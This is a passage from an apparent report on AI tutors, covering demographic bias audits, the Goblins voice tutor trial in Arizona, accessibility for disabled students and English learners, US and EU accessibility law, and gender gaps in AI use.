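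The exception for disability was GPT-OSS 20B, which gave disabled Indian students slightly more complex text. Gupta and colleagues suggest that its training in mathematical reasoning may be responsible, but they did not test this.

### What a tutor knows about its student

Many tutors never receive a profile like the ones in these audits. Gupta and colleagues call their results a lower bound on bias because real products may personalise in further ways, but the results could just as well overestimate the bias of a tutor that has no information about income or disability.

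A tutor might infer some of this information from a student's writing. Tan and colleagues cite research in which language models inferred students' identities from their essays, and Weissburg and colleagues cite a study in which such inferences led to biased marking. But a model that can identify a student's group when asked may not use that information when it teaches. In Tan and colleagues' own test, whatever the models picked up from the essays changed their feedback far less than an explicit label did.

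Chatbots that remember earlier conversations are another possible source. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four ways a model might learn that an American user is Black or white: a first name, a dialect, earlier chats, and a stored note that states the user's race. They sent GPT-5.2 and two smaller models 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, pay or legal advice, and measured how much the cue changed the answer to each question.

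Names and earlier chats produced almost no average gap between Black and white users. Dialect and stated race produced larger gaps, sometimes in opposite directions. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, for example, some cues favoured Black users and others favoured white users. The kind of cue mattered more than the user's race. When the kind of cue was the same, the changes for Black and white users were correlated at 0.98, where 1 means an identical pattern. The correlation was only 0.66 for users of the same race with different kinds of cue.

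An audit that uses only one kind of cue can therefore miss a bias or get its direction wrong. The answers in this study were all either a single number or a yes or no, and none concerned schoolwork, so the result may not carry over to a long tutoring conversation. Still, it suggests that a stored note about the student's background is more of a concern than a tutor's memory of ordinary chats.

### When simpler text is worse

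Simpler text is often better. Teachers in Sierra Leone complained that Gemini's replies were too long for their students, and many people who can do the maths struggle to read text at a grade 11 reading level. Shorter sentences could help most students without removing any of the reasoning.

As with essay feedback, simplification does harm when it leaves out something the student needs. The Scheduled Tribe student in the circuit example had to read what a lamp does before getting to the calculation. An engineering student may find that tedious and close the window, while someone who has forgotten how capacitors work might be grateful for it. The reading level is the same in both cases, so a researcher would have to know what the student already understood to judge the text.

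Less accurate answers would be harder to defend. *Safer for Whom?* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to people with eating disorders, summarises an experiment in which researchers attached user profiles to factual questions. Models answered less accurately when the profile described someone with less education, weaker English or origins outside the United States. If an AI tutor did the same, those students would learn more falsehoods. Neither a readability formula nor Zhao and colleagues' five checks of teaching behaviour would reliably detect these errors.

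### Remedies that researchers have tested

Training a model to teach does not remove the differences. Zhao and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 with TutorRL, a version of it that other researchers had trained by rewarding good tutoring. The table shows the size of r, so lower figures mean more equal treatment.

| Difference between students | Qwen 2.5 | TutorRL |
|---|---|---|
| Tone of corrections, physics | 0.294 | 0.163 |
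| Giving away answers, chemistry | 0.121 | 0.045 |
| Finding mistakes, maths | 0.102 | 0.165 |
| Finding mistakes, physics | 0.150 | 0.212 |
| First language, maths | 0.069 | 0.144 |
| First language, chemistry | 0.114 | 0.177 |
| First language, physics | 0.081 | 0.137 |

The first four rows average over all the students' attributes, and the last three over all five teaching behaviours. TutorRL's tone when correcting students varied less between groups, but how well it found their mistakes varied more, and the gap by first language grew in every subject. Its training rewarded good teaching in general, not equal teaching, so the comparison only indirectly tests whether training can reduce bias.

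Changing the model helps only if someone tests the replacement. Gupta and colleagues argue that switching does not solve the problem, because all four of their models simplified text for poor students. But the size of the gap varied widely between models, and for disability one model's gap ran in the opposite direction. Carnegie Learning built LiveHint AI so that each part can use a different model, which at least makes it possible to change models in response to an audit.

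Standard corrections to the data have worked poorly in a related field, predicting which learners will drop out of online courses. Delikoura and colleagues describe a study of such prediction software, based on more than 52,000 people. The researchers tried repeating the records of small groups to give them more weight, and tried building a separate model for each group. Neither method reduced bias, and both could make it worse for some groups. Repeating records led the software to exaggerate patterns from a few people, and the separate models had too little data.

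Two simple proposals remain untested. Gupta and colleagues suggest that tutors offer explanations at several levels and let the student choose. The post on Digital Promise's website suggests letting students choose their language instead of having the tutor switch automatically. Both proposals avoid guessing based on a student's identity, but students who underestimate themselves may always pick the easy version.

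The four audits also did not test giving the model evidence of what the student knows, the remedy that follows most directly from their design. Researchers could add a student's last ten answers to each profile and repeat the comparison. If the gap between rich and poor students disappeared, a developer could largely solve the problem by giving the tutor students' past work instead of their background. If the gap remained, the model would be using income even when it had better information, and the developer would have to keep income out of the prompt.

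## Access for learners with disabilities and English learners: a voice tutor in Arizona

Most of the AI tutors in the earlier sections expect students to read replies and type answers. Goblins, an AI maths tutor, also lets them talk and write by hand. Deer Valley, a school district in Arizona, introduced it to about 6,000 middle-school students in 2025–26. According to Barshay, it appeared to reach English learners and students with disabilities, who are often hard to engage. Speech removes a barrier for many of these students but creates new ones for students who are deaf or whose speech the software mishears.

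### Speech and handwriting in Deer Valley

The company, Goblins, describes Deer Valley as a suburban, middle-income district. Teachers there chose which problems to assign and could upload their own. Students worked on a virtual whiteboard and could explain their steps aloud. The tutor replied in text, drawings or speech, and could converse in Spanish and six other languages. A cartoon avatar could speak the replies, and teachers could have it copy their face and voice.

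In *What Makes Goblins So Engaging?*, the company's chief executive, Sawyer Altman, writes that when he was a teacher, early chatbots did not work for his students because a confused student often doesn't know what to ask. Goblins therefore checks the student's working and steps in without waiting for a question. Students in Tennessee had the same difficulty with Khanmigo.

Half of the students in Deer Valley solved at least two problems a week with Goblins, but only 6 percent used it for at least half an hour a week, which is often the recommended amount for learning software. Typically, 5 percent of students use such software as recommended.

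Barshay gives no figures for English learners or students with disabilities. Jing Liu, who ran both this study and the Maryland trial, suspects that the spoken conversation and the avatar drew these students in. Another possible explanation is that their teachers assigned them more work. Teachers were advised to use Goblins with struggling students, but some gave it to whole classes and others never used it. Researchers could separate the two explanations by taking students with the same assignments, switching off speech for a random half, and comparing the two groups.

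### Why the higher scores do not prove an effect

Students who solved at least two problems a week on Goblins, or more than 50 over the year, scored 0.11 SD higher on the year-end maths test than similar students who used it less or not at all. Accelerate, the non-profit that commissioned the study, equates this with about three more months of learning. But students were not randomly assigned to use Goblins, and Barshay warns that the regular users may simply have been more motivated.

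Even a modest difference in motivation could produce a gap of this size. Suppose regular users were half an SD more motivated than the others and, among students with the same earlier scores, each extra SD of motivation goes with 0.2 SD more on the final test. Regular users would then score 0.10 SD higher even if Goblins had no effect. Differences between teachers could also produce a gap, because a teacher who assigns problems every week may also be better organised.

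Goblins could still have caused the whole difference. Two problems a week probably take 10 to 15 minutes, or six to nine hours over a school year. A gain of 0.11 SD in that time would be roughly twice the gain per hour in Tennessee, but close to the gain per hour for ASSISTments in Maine. Accelerate hopes to commission a randomised trial.

Altman makes a much stronger claim, that 55 percent of Goblins users improved by at least 0.26 SD, compared with 4.7 percent of Khan Academy users in an earlier study. But the share of students who improved is a poor measure of a tutor's contribution, because individual scores vary a good deal from year to year. If the correlation between two years' scores is 0.8, about a third of students will improve by at least 0.26 SD relative to their peers without any new help.

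### Too much to read

A text chat is hardest for students who read slowly, including many dyslexic students, English learners and deaf students whose first language is a sign language. Language models often make this worse by writing difficult text. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) compared several models with expert human tutors and found that every model's replies were substantially harder to read.

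Reading the text aloud helps some learners more than others. Digital Promise's *When Text-to-Speech Helps in Math* (2026) describes an analysis of a question from the American national maths test for eighth-graders, covering more than 2,000 students who chose to have the computer read to them. These students were more likely than others to be low-performing, to have a disability or to be learning English.

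Among students at the lowest of four achievement levels, those who listened to the problem for longer, up to about 25 seconds, were more likely to get it right. One level higher, students who kept turning the voice on and off were less likely to get it right. At the top two levels, listening had no consistent relationship with accuracy.

These associations don't establish cause and effect. Persistent students may both listen and think longer, and a student may toggle the voice because the problem has already confused them. Still, a tutor could reasonably read the problem aloud in one smooth passage and keep its replies to a few seconds.

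### One equation, two learners

Blind and dyslexic students may both want a tutor that talks, but they need different things from it. Take the equation

(x + 3) / 4 = 5

with the x + 3 written above a fraction line and the 4 below. Multiplying both sides by 4 gives x + 3 = 20, so x is 17. A blind student who uses a screen reader may hear quite different versions of it.

| What the tutor sends | What the student may hear | Solution |
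|---|---|---|
| A picture with no description | "Image" | None |
| Plain text, (x+3)/4=5 | "x plus 3 slash 4 equals 5" | 17 or 4.25 |
| Structured maths | "Fraction, x plus 3 over 4, end fraction, equals 5" | 17 |

The plain text is ambiguous because many screen readers skip brackets at their normal settings. The student may think only the 3 is divided by 4, which would make x equal 4.25. Structured maths uses a code such as MathML, which records what is above and below the fraction line. With suitable software, the student can move through the equation part by part or read it on a braille display.

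Suppose the student subtracts 3 too early, writes x / 4 = 2 and concludes that x is 8. Circling the 4 on a whiteboard and saying "Look at this" wouldn't help a blind student, so the tutor has to say where the mistake is and what it is: "In your second line, you subtracted 3 while x + 3 was still divided by 4." The student then needs to be able to find and change that line from the keyboard.

A dyslexic student who makes the same mistake can usually see the fraction, and its layout helps. The tutor should keep the equation on screen and highlight the 4 while it speaks, so the student doesn't have to remember the equation or search for it in a paragraph. It should accept a spoken or handwritten answer and ignore spelling.

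Neither student needs an easier equation. A tutor that chose simpler algebra when told a student was dyslexic would make the same mistake as the models that wrote less about analysis when told an essay's writer had a learning disability.

Diagrams are harder to convey than equations. A description of a graph has to include what the student needs to solve the problem but not the solution itself. "A line that crosses the vertical axis at 2" gives away the answer if the task is to find where the line crosses that axis. A language model may also describe the graph wrongly, and a blind student may have no way to check.

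*Touching or Chatting* (2026) studied how blind and low-vision people learn about complex chart types by chatting with a language model or touching raised charts. The researchers refined the chat interface with a blind co-author. The screen reader announced when the model was "thinking" and read out each reply when it arrived. Every message began with a hidden label naming the speaker, and headings let users jump between messages without listening to the whole conversation again.

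A blind student has to operate tutoring software as well as learn from it. In *From Struggle to Success* (2026), 12 screen-reader users tried AskEase, an AI assistant that gives step-by-step guidance for using a computer. It produced significant improvements, but the participants were learning to use computers rather than studying a school subject.

### When the software mishears

A voice tutor must first turn speech into text. Researchers measure how well software does this with the word error rate:

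WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the software replaced, D is the number it missed, I is the number it added, and N is the number the speaker said. The rate can exceed 100 percent if the software adds many words.

Children's speech is usually harder for software to recognise than adults'. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) reviews a test in preschool classrooms in which the error rate was 12 percent for adults and 18 percent for children aged 3 to 5. In recordings from American homes, the rate was 30 to 37 percent for adults and 21 to 111 percent for children, with the highest rates for the youngest. Students in Deer Valley were older, so the software probably made fewer mistakes with them.

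*Arabic Little STT* (2025) tested versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on Arabic-speaking children. A small version had an error rate of 158 percent on the children's speech, compared with 66 and 31 percent on two collections of mostly adult Arabic speech. The best version still had an error rate of 66 percent on the children's speech. A voice tutor may therefore fail to recognise what a child says, even in a language it offers.

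*End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) found higher error rates for children with more severe symptoms of autism than for other children in the same age group. Error rates may also be higher for students who stammer or have cerebral palsy, and for English learners with strong accents. Altman writes that Goblins is very good at inferring what students mean, even in a busy classroom, but gives no error rates.

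The overall error rate is also a poor guide to the harm done in a maths lesson. If a student says "so I think x equals fifteen", missing the "so" and hearing "fifty" instead of "fifteen" each count as one wrong word in six, but only the second error turns a right answer into a wrong one.

Such mistakes can also distort the tutor's estimate of what the student knows. In the Taipei section's example of knowledge tracing, a student who has the skill answers correctly 80 percent of the time. If the software mishears one right answer in ten, it will record only 72 percent of the student's answers as correct and tend to give the student more practice than they need. A tutor could prevent much of this by repeating the answer and asking the student to confirm it. For a dyslexic student, it should repeat the answer aloud as well as in writing.

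Many deaf students need captions in place of speech, and a way to answer by typing or touch. *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (2026) compares voice control with a touch interface that uses a language model. Other researchers are trying to generate sign language. In *SignGPT* (2026), 12 Deaf users of American Sign Language rated computer-generated signed replies to 1,000 signed questions. *Human-Centered Editable Speech-to-Sign-Language Generation via Streaming Conformer-Transformer and Resampling Hook* (2025) tested signed animations with 20 deaf or hard-of-hearing adults and five interpreters. These studies tested communication with adults. A tutor would also need to sign technical terms accurately and understand a child's signed explanation.

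### Tutoring in another language

A tutor that speaks an English learner's first language can distinguish trouble with the subject from trouble with English, which are hard to tell apart in an English text chat. For example, a student who misses a question about discounts may understand percentages but not know the word "discount". If the student can answer the same question in Spanish, they need help with English vocabulary rather than percentages.

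A student who speaks Spanish at home but has always gone to school in English may not know the word "denominator" in either language. Many of these students will also have to take their maths tests in English. A sensible tutor might explain the idea in Spanish, give the English term, and then ask the student to use it.

Speaking to a machine may also be less embarrassing than speaking in front of a class. Chalkbeat's *Teachers lean on AI to help English learners* (2025) describes students in New York who steer a small robot with spoken instructions. Their literacy coach, Selina Yu Ye, says they now practise academic vocabulary instead of staying silent. This is one educator's impression, but a trial could easily test it by measuring how much students say.

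### Pauses, interruptions and distraction

A voice tutor usually detects that a student has finished speaking by waiting for a pause. It may therefore interrupt students who stammer, translate in their heads or think slowly. A button that students press when they finish speaking avoids this problem, if they can operate it.

Students with attention difficulties, including many with ADHD, may find a moving avatar distracting or lose track of a long reply. But a tutor that responds immediately could help them keep going, so the overall effect is hard to predict without a trial.

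*Designing Needs- and Attention-Aware AI Learning Tools for Engineering Education* (2026) examined how engineering students felt about using chatbots, especially students who struggle to concentrate. Students thought chatbots helped most by making them feel less incompetent. They saw a moderate benefit to their sense of control and the smallest benefit to their connection with other people. Feeling more competent has value in itself, but it is weak evidence of learning. In Turkey, an ordinary chatbot raised students' practice scores but lowered their exam scores.

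Some developers of tools for autistic people have focused on conversation skills instead of school subjects. *SocialWise* (Tang, 2026) presents a prototype in which users practise situations such as ordering food, by text or voice, and receive feedback on their tone and other ways to phrase things. The prototype shows that such software can be built, but it does not show that practising with it improves users' conversations outside the program.

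### Why there are so few answers about learning

User studies with a dozen participants work well for finding obstacles. If three of 12 blind users can't find the reply box, the developer can tell something is wrong without a statistical test. Measuring learning takes far more people: a trial would need about 2,600 students with a given disability to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of 0.11 SD, or about 1,300 if earlier scores explained half of the variation in final ones.

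Few districts have that many dyslexic students willing to take part, and none has that many blind students. Even the Khanmigo trial was too imprecise to show whether students in special education gained anything. It combined all disabilities in one group, which makes the sample larger but averages results across students with different needs. For example, a spoken reply might help a dyslexic student but be useless to a deaf one.

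Researchers could instead switch each student repeatedly between two versions of a tutor, in random order, and test what they learned from each. This needs fewer students because each student's results are compared with their own. It works best for short units of material, since students can't unlearn what the first version taught them.

The shortage of evidence extends beyond disabled students. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on AI tutors in general and found much less evidence about adapting help to the learner, or about what people learned, than about the quality of the tutors' replies.

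### Advice for students who refuse, withdraw or despair

Some students can use the software but reject the lesson. *TutorCaseBench*, published in October 2026, tests how AI tutors respond to them. Its researchers used Google's Gemini models to turn 300 published case studies of students with learning and behavioural difficulties into 923 short dialogues. Each dialogue ends at a difficult moment, such as a refusal to work. The tutor receives the dialogue and one sentence about the setting, but no history of the student.

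The researchers asked 11 models either for the tutor's next reply or for a plan covering several weeks. Another model then compared each answer with the strategies that had worked in the original case, usually two or three. An answer succeeded if it matched at least one. In a separate test, the models had to pick the best strategy from four options, so guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time.

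| Model | Next reply | Long-term plan | Picking a strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.0% | 43.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 40.6% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.5% | 35.2% | 62.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.6% | 37.4% | 53.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43.0% | 19.0% | 51.7% |

Claude Opus 4.7 did best on replies and plans combined, at 55.8 percent. The researchers conclude that models are better at recognising a suitable strategy than at producing one, but for the three strongest models this is true only of the long-term plans. Their immediate replies succeeded slightly more often than their choices among four options, although the two scores are not strictly comparable.

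The researchers read 50 cases in which every model had failed. In one, a student refused to present her work because she thought it was wrong, and called herself stupid. The models told her that mistakes were fine, but her teacher had checked the work with her before she presented it and confirmed that it was right. In another, an autistic student took "5 times more" to mean adding 5. The models explained multiplication, but the difficulty was the wording, and simpler words such as "double" and "triple" would have resolved it.

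In other cases, the models intervened too much. They kept coaching a quiet student who was nervously teaching part of a lesson, while the documented approach was to sit down and let him lead. When a student became disruptive over a reading task, they tried to calm him and get him back to it instead of offering a different activity.

Some of the weaker models relied heavily on stock phrases. Llama 4 Maverick included "take a deep breath" in half of its immediate replies. Giving the models strategies from similar cases raised their success with immediate replies by an average of 9.9 percentage points, but did not improve their long-term plans.

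The scores probably understate how often the advice was reasonable, because the test counts every strategy except the documented one as a failure, even though others could have worked. The main results include no score for experienced teachers, who might also miss the documented strategy if they saw only six lines of dialogue. Twelve university students checked a sample of the material against the original papers and mostly found it faithful, but they did not judge whether the strategies were the best available. The models tested are also no longer the newest.

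The examples are more informative than the percentages. In several, the right response depended on knowledge of the student that a tutor could get from a teacher's notes. But those notes would also contain the kind of labels that led models to lower their expectations in the audits. A note such as "check her work before she presents" is safer and more useful than one such as "emotional difficulties".

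### What the accessibility guidelines cover

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) are the usual technical standard for making websites and apps accessible. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, published version 2.1 in 2018. It has three levels, A, AA and AAA, and laws generally require the first two. Several of its rules apply directly to an AI tutor.

| Rule | Level | What it means for a chat or voice tutor |
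|---|---|---|
| Text alternatives | A | Diagrams and pictures of equations have descriptions that serve the same purpose |
| Keyboard | A | Students can write, send and review messages without a mouse |
| Adjustable timing | A | Students can switch off or extend most time limits |
| Pause, stop, hide | A | Students can stop an avatar that keeps moving beside the exercise |
| Captions | A | A video of a talking avatar has captions |
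| Language of parts | AA | A Spanish sentence in an English chat carries a code that tells the screen reader how to pronounce it |
| Status messages | AA | A screen reader can announce a new reply without moving the student away from the exercise |

A tutor could meet all of these rules and still be of little use to some students. The guidelines require a simpler version or other support for text that takes more than about nine years of schooling to read, but only at level AAA, which the law usually doesn't require. Sign-language interpretation is also at level AAA. The guidelines set no maximum error rate for speech recognition and don't address whether an explanation teaches anything. The Consortium acknowledges that even level AAA will not make content accessible to everyone, particularly people with cognitive, language and learning disabilities.

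Accessibility is also much harder to check in an AI tutor than on an ordinary website, because the tutor writes new content in every conversation, while an inspector can check a fixed page once. It may send one equation as structured maths and the next as ambiguous plain text. Developers would need to run a large set of sample questions through the tutor and check the replies automatically, then repeat this whenever they change the model.

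### The duties of American schools

Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act bars state and local governments, including public schools and universities, from discriminating against disabled people. In April 2024, the US Department of Justice adopted a rule that requires these public bodies' websites and apps to meet WCAG 2.1 level AA. According to Campus Technology's *DOJ Extends Deadline for ADA Title II Compliance* (2026), the rule covers student portals, mobile apps and material in learning platforms. It also covers tools that a school provides under a contract or licence, so a district can't avoid the rule by buying its tutor from a company.

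On 20 April 2026, four days before the first deadline, the department postponed both deadlines by about a year. Its guidance for *State and Local Governments* (2026) gives the dates now in force:

| Public body | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Population of 50,000 or more | 26 April 2027 |
| Population under 50,000, and all special district governments | 26 April 2028 |

Population means the number of people in the area the body serves, not the number of pupils. Deer Valley, with 42 schools, almost certainly has the earlier deadline.

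In *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026), the Department of Justice argues that it overestimated the staff and technology available. It had expected software to do more of the work, but generative AI still can't reliably repair inaccessible material on a large scale. A member of Congress had made the same point about science and maths material. The department adds that public bodies are now using AI to produce a lot of new content that may also be inaccessible.

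Accessibility organisations opposed the delay. They argued that developers can make even the most complex learning technology accessible if they plan for it from the start, and that waiting would deny disabled students an equal education. The department estimates that the delay will save $2.8 billion over ten years but could not quantify the cost to disabled people.

It accepts that some people will have to request accessible versions of documents and wait for them. That wait may be tolerable for a form, but a student stuck on an equation needs the hint during the lesson.

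Schools' older obligation to make their services accessible still applies, whatever the technical deadline. A school may be exempt from a particular change if the change would cause an undue burden or fundamentally alter the service, but the school has to justify this in writing. The department is also considering changes to the rule's substance. If it proposes none and sees no reason for further delay, it expects to enforce the rule on the new dates.

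### Europe's narrower protection for pupils

The European Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025. It covers specific consumer products and services, including computers, smartphones, e-books and online shopping, but not education. A company that sells an AI tutor to families through its website must therefore make the purchase accessible, but it is less clear whether the tutoring itself must be accessible too.

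The Act exempts service providers with fewer than ten staff and a turnover of no more than €2 million, which would include some new tutoring companies. Service contracts signed before the Act took effect can continue unchanged until they expire or until 28 June 2030, whichever comes first.

A separate 2016 directive requires public bodies in the EU to make their websites and apps accessible. However, each country can exempt school and nursery websites and apps, except for essential administrative functions such as enrolment. In a country that uses this exemption, a blind pupil at a public school may therefore have a clearer right to an accessible enrolment form than to an accessible maths tutor.

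## Gender gaps in use and gender-sensitive design

In most surveys, women use chatbots less than men do. Some researchers hope to help girls by changing a tutor's examples, its character or how it responds to mistakes. This gender-sensitive design takes account of documented differences between girls and boys without assuming that they apply to any individual. Critics worry that a tutor designed around stereotypes of what girls like will teach girls those stereotypes. Trials with language-model tutors have so far done little to settle the question.

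### How much less women use AI

Otis, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI*, combined 18 studies covering more than 140,000 people around the world and found a gender gap in the use of generative AI in nearly all regions, sectors and occupations. Charter, a publication about work, reported that women were less likely than men to use AI in 15 of the 16 studies in an earlier version of the analysis. The exception was a study of technology workers in a handful of countries, where women were slightly more likely than men to use it at work more than once a week.

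Three of the researchers updated the analysis in 2026 with 76 sources from more than 100 countries. Ethier (2026), in *A 22% Gender Gap In AI Use That Is Barely Budging*, reports that 47.8 percent of men and 39.3 percent of women used generative AI. As the title indicates, men's rate was 22 percent higher than women's, which means women were 18 percent less likely to use it. The gap narrowed in earlier years but has stayed at about 16 percent since early 2025.

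Lack of access explains only part of the gender gap in AI use. In field experiments by Otis and colleagues, women were 12 to 14 percent less likely than men to take up AI when both had the same opportunity to try it, according to the essay *Are women missing out on AI*. A German study described by the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform found an 8 percent gap after adjusting for age, education, income, occupation, skills and attitudes.

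### A Norwegian survey and an imaginary ban

Most of the pooled surveys cover adults in general, but *Will Artificial Intelligence Get in the Way of Achieving Gender Equality?* (Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson, 2024) surveyed 595 students at NHH, a leading Norwegian business school, between November 2023 and April 2024. The students answered anonymously in compulsory lectures. About 76 percent of men and 61 percent of women used AI at least occasionally, and men were about twice as likely to pay for a subscription (23 against 11 percent). Differences in choice of subject cannot explain these gaps, because all the students followed the same programme.

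In an experiment within the survey, students imagined taking an eight-week course on environmental policy. A random half imagined that the professor explicitly allowed ChatGPT, and the rest imagined that the professor explicitly forbade it. Students then rated how likely they were to use it throughout the course. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

| Professor's rule | Men | Women | Gap (points) |
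|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT allowed | 87.3% | 82.8% | 4.5 |
| ChatGPT forbidden | 66.7% | 45.6% | 21.1 |

The ban reduced intended use among both men and women, but it widened the gap between them by 16.6 points. The 95 percent confidence interval, estimated from the group sizes, runs from about 3 to 30 points, so the direction is much more certain than the amount. When AI was allowed, a gap of 4.5 points remained. That gap is not statistically significant, but the true gap could be as large as 13 points, so the data don't establish Carvajal and colleagues' claim that it closes completely.

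The students were answering questions about an imaginary course, and women may be less willing to admit that they would break a rule. The researchers doubt that this explains the result, because the ban had its largest effect on women with the best admission grades, and they see no simple reason why the wish to look good would vary with grades. But they also suggest that these women may care more about what their professors think of them, which would be such a reason.

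A real policy change gives the experiment some support. NHH published clear guidelines on AI in December 2023. Among students surveyed before then, men were more likely than women to use AI "all the time", but this difference had disappeared among those surveyed afterwards. However, the second group was small and made up of different students, and the men in it were still more likely than the women to pay for a subscription.

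Women at NHH also had more doubts about AI. Half of them disagreed that using ChatGPT to help with assignments was cheating, compared with 64 percent of men. Only 15 percent thought it would improve their grades, compared with 28 percent of men. Adjusting for many such attitudes and experiences shrinks the 15-point gap in use to less than one point. This does not show that the attitudes cause the gap, because frequent use may lead people to like a tool and stop thinking of it as cheating.

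### Whether the gap among students has narrowed

The gender gap in having ever tried AI is closing, at least in the United States. In Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026), a survey of 5,119 American adults, women were almost as likely as men to have tried AI, although men were still more likely to use chatbots every day. Pew's *Demographic differences in how teens use and view AI* reports that American boys and girls aged 13 to 17 used chatbots at similar rates in autumn 2025, and for much the same tasks.

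Male university students still tend to use AI more often than female students. Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) describes a survey of more than 6,000 students at seven British universities, in which 59 percent of men and 44 percent of women used AI regularly.

| Survey | Measure | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHH students, 2023–24 (Carvajal and colleagues) | At least occasional use | 76% | 61% |
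| British students, published 2026 (Times Higher Education) | Regular use | 59% | 44% |
| US adults, 2024 (Pew Research Center) | Ever used a chatbot | 39% | 28% |
| US adults, 2026 (Pew Research Center) | Ever use a chatbot | 50% | 47% |
| US adults, 2026 (Pew Research Center) | Daily use | 27% | 20% |

The two student surveys, taken more than two years apart, both show a gap of 15 points. They differ in country, subjects and wording, so they are weak evidence that the gap has not changed. At Middlebury, an American liberal arts college, men were 10 points more likely than women to use AI after adjusting for other characteristics, and the difference was larger for weekly use (*Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025)).

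Surveys of the same population can also differ widely. In the British survey, 32 percent of students said they did not use AI for their studies, but *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) found that 94 percent of British undergraduates used it for assessed work. When surveys differ this much, a change of a few points in the gender gap from one to another means little.

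People may also misreport their use. The Shorenstein Center's *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026) compared a survey of American adults with records of desktop browsing. Women were more likely than men to say that they had never used AI, but the browsing records showed no significant difference. In those records, men who used AI spent 4.6 percent of their browsing time on it, compared with 2.9 percent for women who used it. The gap in time is therefore not just a result of how people report their use, although the records leave out phones.

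The NHH data suggest that some women catch up as they go through university. Most of the gap came from the first-year course, where only 34 percent of women were regular users, compared with at least 85 percent in later years.

None of these surveys measured use of school-assigned tutors. When a teacher schedules the sessions, as in Sierra Leone, girls and boys get about the same amount of time, whatever they would have chosen. The gap matters more for tutors that students have to open on their own.

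### Whether using AI less is a loss

Women who use AI less may be missing useful help, or they may be avoiding the kind of harm that an ordinary chatbot caused in the Turkish experiment. Carvajal and colleagues did not measure learning, and they acknowledge that top female students might do better at school because they avoid AI.

When 1,143 Norwegian managers rated invented job candidates, women with top grades scored 7.6 percent higher if their profile listed expertise in generative AI, and men got no similar bonus. This gives women a reason to learn to use AI, but it doesn't show that they should use it for their statistics homework.

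Students' self-reports are also inconclusive. In *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on academic development of Chinese students* (2026), men in the humanities and social sciences reported larger gains from AI than women did in creativity, independent thinking and motivation, but about the same gains in academic performance.

A ban on AI that men are more likely than women to ignore is a poor policy. If AI helps with the course, the students who obey the ban fall behind, and if AI does harm, the ban fails to protect many of the men. A university that wants unaided work can hold a supervised exam, and one that is happy for students to use a tutor can explicitly permit it. Giving explicit permission takes almost no effort and has better experimental support than most of the changes to the tutor described below.

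### Learning companions before language models

The best-known case for treating girls and boys differently comes from maths software of the 2000s and early 2010s. *Gender Differences in the Use and Benefit of Advanced Learning Technologies* (Arroyo, Burleson and colleagues, 2013) reported four studies with hundreds of American school students. Some versions of the software included learning companions, cartoon characters that appeared beside the problem and offered encouragement.

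The tutoring software improved both girls' and boys' maths and their attitudes to it, but some features helped one group more than the other. Girls were more willing to ask for hints and spent longer reading them. They also tended to benefit more overall, especially with an on-screen companion. Arroyo and colleagues concluded that tutoring software should probably respond differently to girls and boys.

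Their results also fit a simpler rule based on hint use rather than gender. If girls gained more because they read the hints, boys who read them should gain too, and any student who skips them needs the same nudge. The software could detect who was skipping hints, so it didn't need to use gender as a proxy. A companion also combines a face, a gender, a friendly message and an interruption, so a benefit from the whole package does not show which of these a designer should copy.

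These companions used prewritten messages. A language model can comment on a student's specific mistake, which might make encouragement more convincing or make the cartoon character unnecessary. No published trial with a language-model tutor appears to have randomly varied the tutor's gender and compared what girls and boys learned.

### The tutor's character and manner

Designers who give a maths tutor a woman's face or voice hope that girls will see maths as something women do. But a female character who is always patient and available may also reinforce the idea, in boys as well as girls, that helping is women's work. Letting students choose the character avoids assigning one by gender, but if most girls choose women and most boys choose men, the character's effect becomes harder to study.

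Goblins avatars that copy the teacher's face and voice differ in gender from class to class. Comparing those classes would be a poor test of how an avatar's gender affects students, because a class with a female avatar usually has a female teacher.

The one relevant test of a tutor's manner, by Chung and colleagues in Taipei, compared three teaching styles and found no significant difference on average. That average could hide a style that helped girls and put off boys, though nothing in the published results suggests one.

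### Encouragement and private practice

Encouragement after a mistake is supposed to help students who take an error as proof that they are bad at maths. The argument for aiming it at girls is that they tend to be less confident. At NHH, students wrote a prompt to find the name of an optical illusion, and 81 percent of men but only 60 percent of women had some confidence that theirs would work. Men's prompts worked more often (37 percent of the time, against 28 percent for women's), but men were also more likely to be overconfident.

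Women were also less persistent. When ChatGPT did not give them what they wanted, 45 percent of women and 29 percent of men usually made at most one more attempt. Suppose a tutor responded to this by encouraging women only. Among the students in the survey, it would reach about 120 women who tend to stop early, but it would miss about 95 men who do the same and interrupt nearly 150 women who were going to carry on anyway. Encouraging whoever stops after a mistake would reach the right students without any record of gender. (Retrying a prompt is not the same as persisting with algebra, but the same reasoning applies wherever the two groups overlap this much.)

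A language model may add encouragement when told that a student is a girl, even if nobody designed it to, as the essay audit found. A developer who wants warmer feedback should therefore check that it still includes criticism.

Practising privately with an AI tutor lets students who hate being wrong in front of classmates make mistakes unseen. If boys dominate class discussion, girls might gain more from this. But the students in the Tennessee trial could ask Khanmigo questions without their classmates hearing and mostly did not, so embarrassment was probably not the main thing stopping them. The trial did not compare private help with public help, however. Privacy also does not help a student who worries that using AI at all is cheating, and who needs to hear from the teacher that it is allowed.

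### Who holds the tablet

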